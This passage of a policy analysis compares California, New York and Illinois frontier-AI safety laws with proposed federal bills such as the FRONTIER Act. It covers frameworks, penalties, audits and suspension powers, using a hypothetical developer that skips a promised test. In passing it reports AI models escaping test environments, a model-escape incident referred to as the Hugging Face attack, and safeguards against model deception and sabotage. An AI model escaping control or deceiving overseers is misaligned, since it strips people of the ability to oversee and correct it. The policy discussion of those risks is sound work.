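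| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The Illinois deadline comes from Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), and the penalties and audit date come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The computing threshold in California and New York is ten times the EU's.

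New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement only identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the act gives officials no safety grounds for rejecting it, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day on top of its unpaid share.

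The Illinois audit revives an idea that California had dropped. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had included outside audits in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed after objections from the technology industry. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported that Wiener predicted audits could return under the next governor. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set standards for AI auditors and create a state registry of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

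### A developer skips a promised test

Suppose a developer covered by all three laws promises in its framework to run a three-week trial before releasing any model. The trial compares how well novices can plan a dangerous biology experiment with and without the model's help. In March 2028 a rival is about to launch, so the developer skips the trial and releases its model on the 10th.

California and New York treat a developer's failure to follow its own framework as a violation, and Illinois requires developers to implement theirs, so each state's attorney general could seek up to $1 million. If the company also claims in the report published with the model that the trial took place, that false statement would be a second violation. The company could then owe up to $2 million in California and $4 million each in New York and Illinois, for a total of $10 million.

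If the model brings in $20 million a week, a three-week delay would cost $60 million in sales. A company that cared only about money might skip the trial even if it were certain to be caught. The fine may deter it less than the publicity and the help a proven violation would give to anyone suing the company.

Enforcement also depends on someone discovering the violation. A careful reader could compare the report with the framework and notice that the trial is missing. California protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a violation to the attorney general, but New York's act includes no such protection. In Illinois, an auditor should discover the omission, but perhaps not until many months after the release.

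The California and New York acts do not let the attorney general order the company to run the trial or withdraw the model, but both leave other legal remedies in place. California's attorney general could argue that violating SB 53 also violates the Unfair Competition Law, and ask a court to stop the violation.

### The developer deletes the promise first

But if the developer removes the sentence about the trial from its framework on 1 March, it breaks no promise by releasing the model on the 10th. If the deletion is a "material modification", the company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so it has until 31 March, three weeks after the release.

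Neither California nor New York defines "material", and no official has to find the company's justification convincing. The company may not mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, so it should not cite scientific reasons for dropping the trial if it did so to beat a rival. It could lawfully say that competitors do not run such trials and it no longer will either.

In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic removed its promise to pause and published its reasons. SB 53 requires no more than that, but it makes a silent deletion unlawful if the change is material, which is an improvement on the 2023 White House pledges.

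These laws also give companies a reason to promise less. A developer risks a penalty if it commits to a three-week trial with a set number of novices, but very little if it commits only to "appropriate testing". New York tries to limit this by requiring companies to describe their methods "in detail" in their frameworks. A regulator could do more by setting minimum contents for the frameworks, as one of the federal bills would.

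### What the state laws leave voluntary

Companies still choose how hard to test and what result would be too dangerous. A framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but California and New York do not require the company to hire any. When it reports on how far outsiders took part in assessing a new model, a company could lawfully state that none did.

Neither act gives officials access to a model before release, so developers still decide whether CAISI tests it. Officials also cannot use either act to stop a release because the model is dangerous. A developer that finds a grave danger, reports it accurately and releases the model anyway has complied with both acts, unless the release violates its own framework. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company complied with its framework, so a company that follows a weak framework should pass.

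New York's regulator, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, can add reporting and publication requirements without new legislation. For example, it could ask for more information after an incident. The act does not mention a similar power over the content of tests.

### Enforcement in California

Only California could have enforced its law during 2026. In February, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken that law, SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026), the group said the model had reached the high-risk threshold for hacking in OpenAI's framework. It argued that OpenAI should therefore have added special safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model before release, but did not appear to have done so.

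OpenAI replied that the group had misread its framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model, which described narrower circumstances in which the safeguards were necessary. If a court accepted that explanation, a company could decide what an unclear promise meant on the day it was supposed to keep it. It would be fairer to read an ambiguous promise as an outsider would have understood it beforehand, since the framework is meant to inform outsiders.

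SB 53 also played little part in the response to the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under more general laws, which let him ask for secure test environments, whereas SB 53 allows only a capped penalty.

### The attempt to override state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order discouraging states from regulating AI. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so Congress is the greater threat to state AI laws.

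In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Institute for Law & AI says Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state laws, and that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos helped persuade Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

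Their next bill, the FRONTIER Act, had no three-year limit. The 22 July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of all three state laws. States could still enforce laws to protect children and general laws such as those Bonta used.

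The July text also leaves a gap between the state and federal rules. Its override of state laws has no separate start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year before they had to publish a federal framework. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California might lose its framework rule that day, and no federal rule would replace it until 1 March 2028. States could argue that the word "new" exempts laws they have already passed, but the companies would surely dispute that.

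Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to these changes.

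### The federal proposals

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, but Trump can veto the bills they pass. The FRONTIER row below describes the bill's July text.

| Proposal | Who tests or checks | Can officials block a release? | Internal use | When duties begin |
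|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Warner) | A process led by the standards agency NIST | No such power announced | No specific duty announced | No date announced |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, with outside auditors and, for the biggest companies, licensed verifiers | Yes, if the catastrophic risk is imminent | Covered | One year after enactment for frameworks and audits, later for verifiers |
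| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Yes, until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations | Reviews happen before release | After the Commerce Department writes regulations |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer and outside evaluators registered with Commerce | Only through a federal judge | A judge could halt use as well as release | No date made public |

The FRONTIER Act is the federal bill closest to the state laws, but it would fix several of their weaknesses. An under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer promise as little as one afternoon of testing unless the regulations allowed it. The bill would also cover companies that spend heavily on AI before they sell much. A developer would qualify as "large" if, over three years, it had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion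 on AI development. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in training costs would be exempt from the main state duties but subject to the bill's.

Penalties would be up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. If the developer in the earlier example went 21 days without running its promised trial, it could owe up to $21 million, and a court could order it to comply. State attorneys general who signed up to receive the federal reports could also bring such cases.

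The biggest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would judge whether the company's protections were adequate, including those for internal use. It would send its report to the company and the government at the same time. The September accord, by contrast, promises reports only to a company's own board.

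If a verifier's report is critical, the company would have 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do in response, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that is enough. The criticism would not automatically stop any of the company's activities. The bill would penalise a company for failing to respond but does not expressly penalise an inadequate response. Commerce could require some corrections through regulation, so the strength of this part of the bill would depend heavily on officials.

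If the verifier believed a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's release, development or internal use. The first order could last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing inside the department, but during that time courts could review the order only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

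The threshold for reporting incidents would be much lower. The developer would have to report any loss of control of a model within 72 hours of having reason to believe it happened, even if nobody was hurt. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack by 23 July at the latest, and regulators might have argued that the warning signs in May set a much earlier deadline.

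The American AI Security Act would go further on testing. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before first releasing it and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill would require a review similar to the voluntary one in the June order, but covering a wider range of dangers.

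The NSA would have 30 days to review a model before release and could take 30 more. If the agency didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway. That protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed NSA could let dangerous models through untested. Since the review is tied to release, the developer's own engineers could presumably use the model during the review. A Senate bill that Hashim, Irwin and Ford described in December would also require approval before release.

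Anthropic's draft gives officials less power to act alone. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that to suspend a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that it posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. Other agencies could not suspend a model. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

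Requiring a hearing before a judge is a sensible protection against officials who want to punish a company they dislike, as Anthropic has reason to fear. But an agent spreading across other companies' computers could do a lot of damage before the hearing. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because it allows an immediate order. However, 45 days is a long time for a company to wait before it can challenge the facts in court.

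Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act is less developed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says it would create a testing process led by NIST and ban software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Senator Maria Cantwell has published a similar plan, without legislative text. NIST would set standards, and both government and outside testers would check models continuously. A committee aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that lawmakers still had to work out how to enforce the plan. If Democrats put Cantwell in charge of the Commerce Committee, her plan may matter more than several bills with finished texts.

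### The case for binding rules now

On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress to regulate it and its competitors before adjourning. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists the company's requests, including common testing methods, independent assessment, clear rules for reporting incidents and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. OpenAI also asked Congress to require models to pass alignment tests before deployment, which none of the three state laws does.

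OpenAI originally opposed SB 53. Stanciuc remarks that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and a large developer can afford tests that might ruin a small one. Still, OpenAI's request fits the strongest argument for a binding rule, which is that no American rival gains by skipping a test if every company must run it. OpenAI could adopt the whole list voluntarily, but it could not make Google or Meta do the same.

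A week later, 20 organisations wrote to Senate leaders. The organisations included Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Institute for Family Studies. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asks Congress to let the government, not the companies, set enforceable safety standards. It also calls for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to pass stronger laws.

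The skipped test shows why the coalition's first demand conflicts with the state laws' basic method. If a company can delete a rule before it becomes inconvenient, the rule gives the public notice but little protection. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements would partly address this problem, depending on how strict the regulations were.

Gottheimer also argues for government testers, saying that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His argument is convincing for weapons, where the most useful knowledge is often classified, but less so for how agents behave inside a company, where METR's staff have more experience than the NSA is known to have.

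### The case against

The federal government has opposed state laws on frontier AI because it worries that overregulation will discourage development, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The White House and some Republicans in Congress prefer voluntary standards and self-regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, wants a federal standard to deal with what he calls a "burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

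The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weak so far. The three laws share most of their definitions, and a developer can satisfy all of them with one framework, a 72-hour reporting system and the Illinois audit. The complaint could grow stronger, because Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and those states may not all copy the same template. Congress could prevent that only by overriding state laws, not by setting a federal minimum, so it has to decide how much it values uniformity.

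The concern about slowing development also applies only weakly to the state laws. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company subject to the main duties, and no state official can block a model's release because it is dangerous. The concern is much more serious for the American AI Security Act, since a 60-day wait could erase much of a leading developer's advantage over foreign competitors. Chinese developers that publish their weights abroad might ignore the NSA. A shorter review for models that add little to what is already available would reduce the delay, though officials would need a quick way to identify such models.

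Lawmakers may also choose the wrong tests. Models beat AISI's Zero Energy network sooner than the institute expected, and tests named in a statute would be harder to replace. This is a good reason to let an agency update the standards, as the FRONTIER Act does, but not a reason to avoid requiring tests.

The administration's conduct weakens its case for voluntary rules. In June, it had Fable 5 withdrawn without a published standard or a prior hearing. Anthropic's draft would stop agencies from suspending a model on their own authority. The FRONTIER Act would also limit the president and every agency, but only when they act on an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who cited a smaller danger could still use export controls, so the bill would leave them freer to act against smaller risks than against imminent catastrophic ones.
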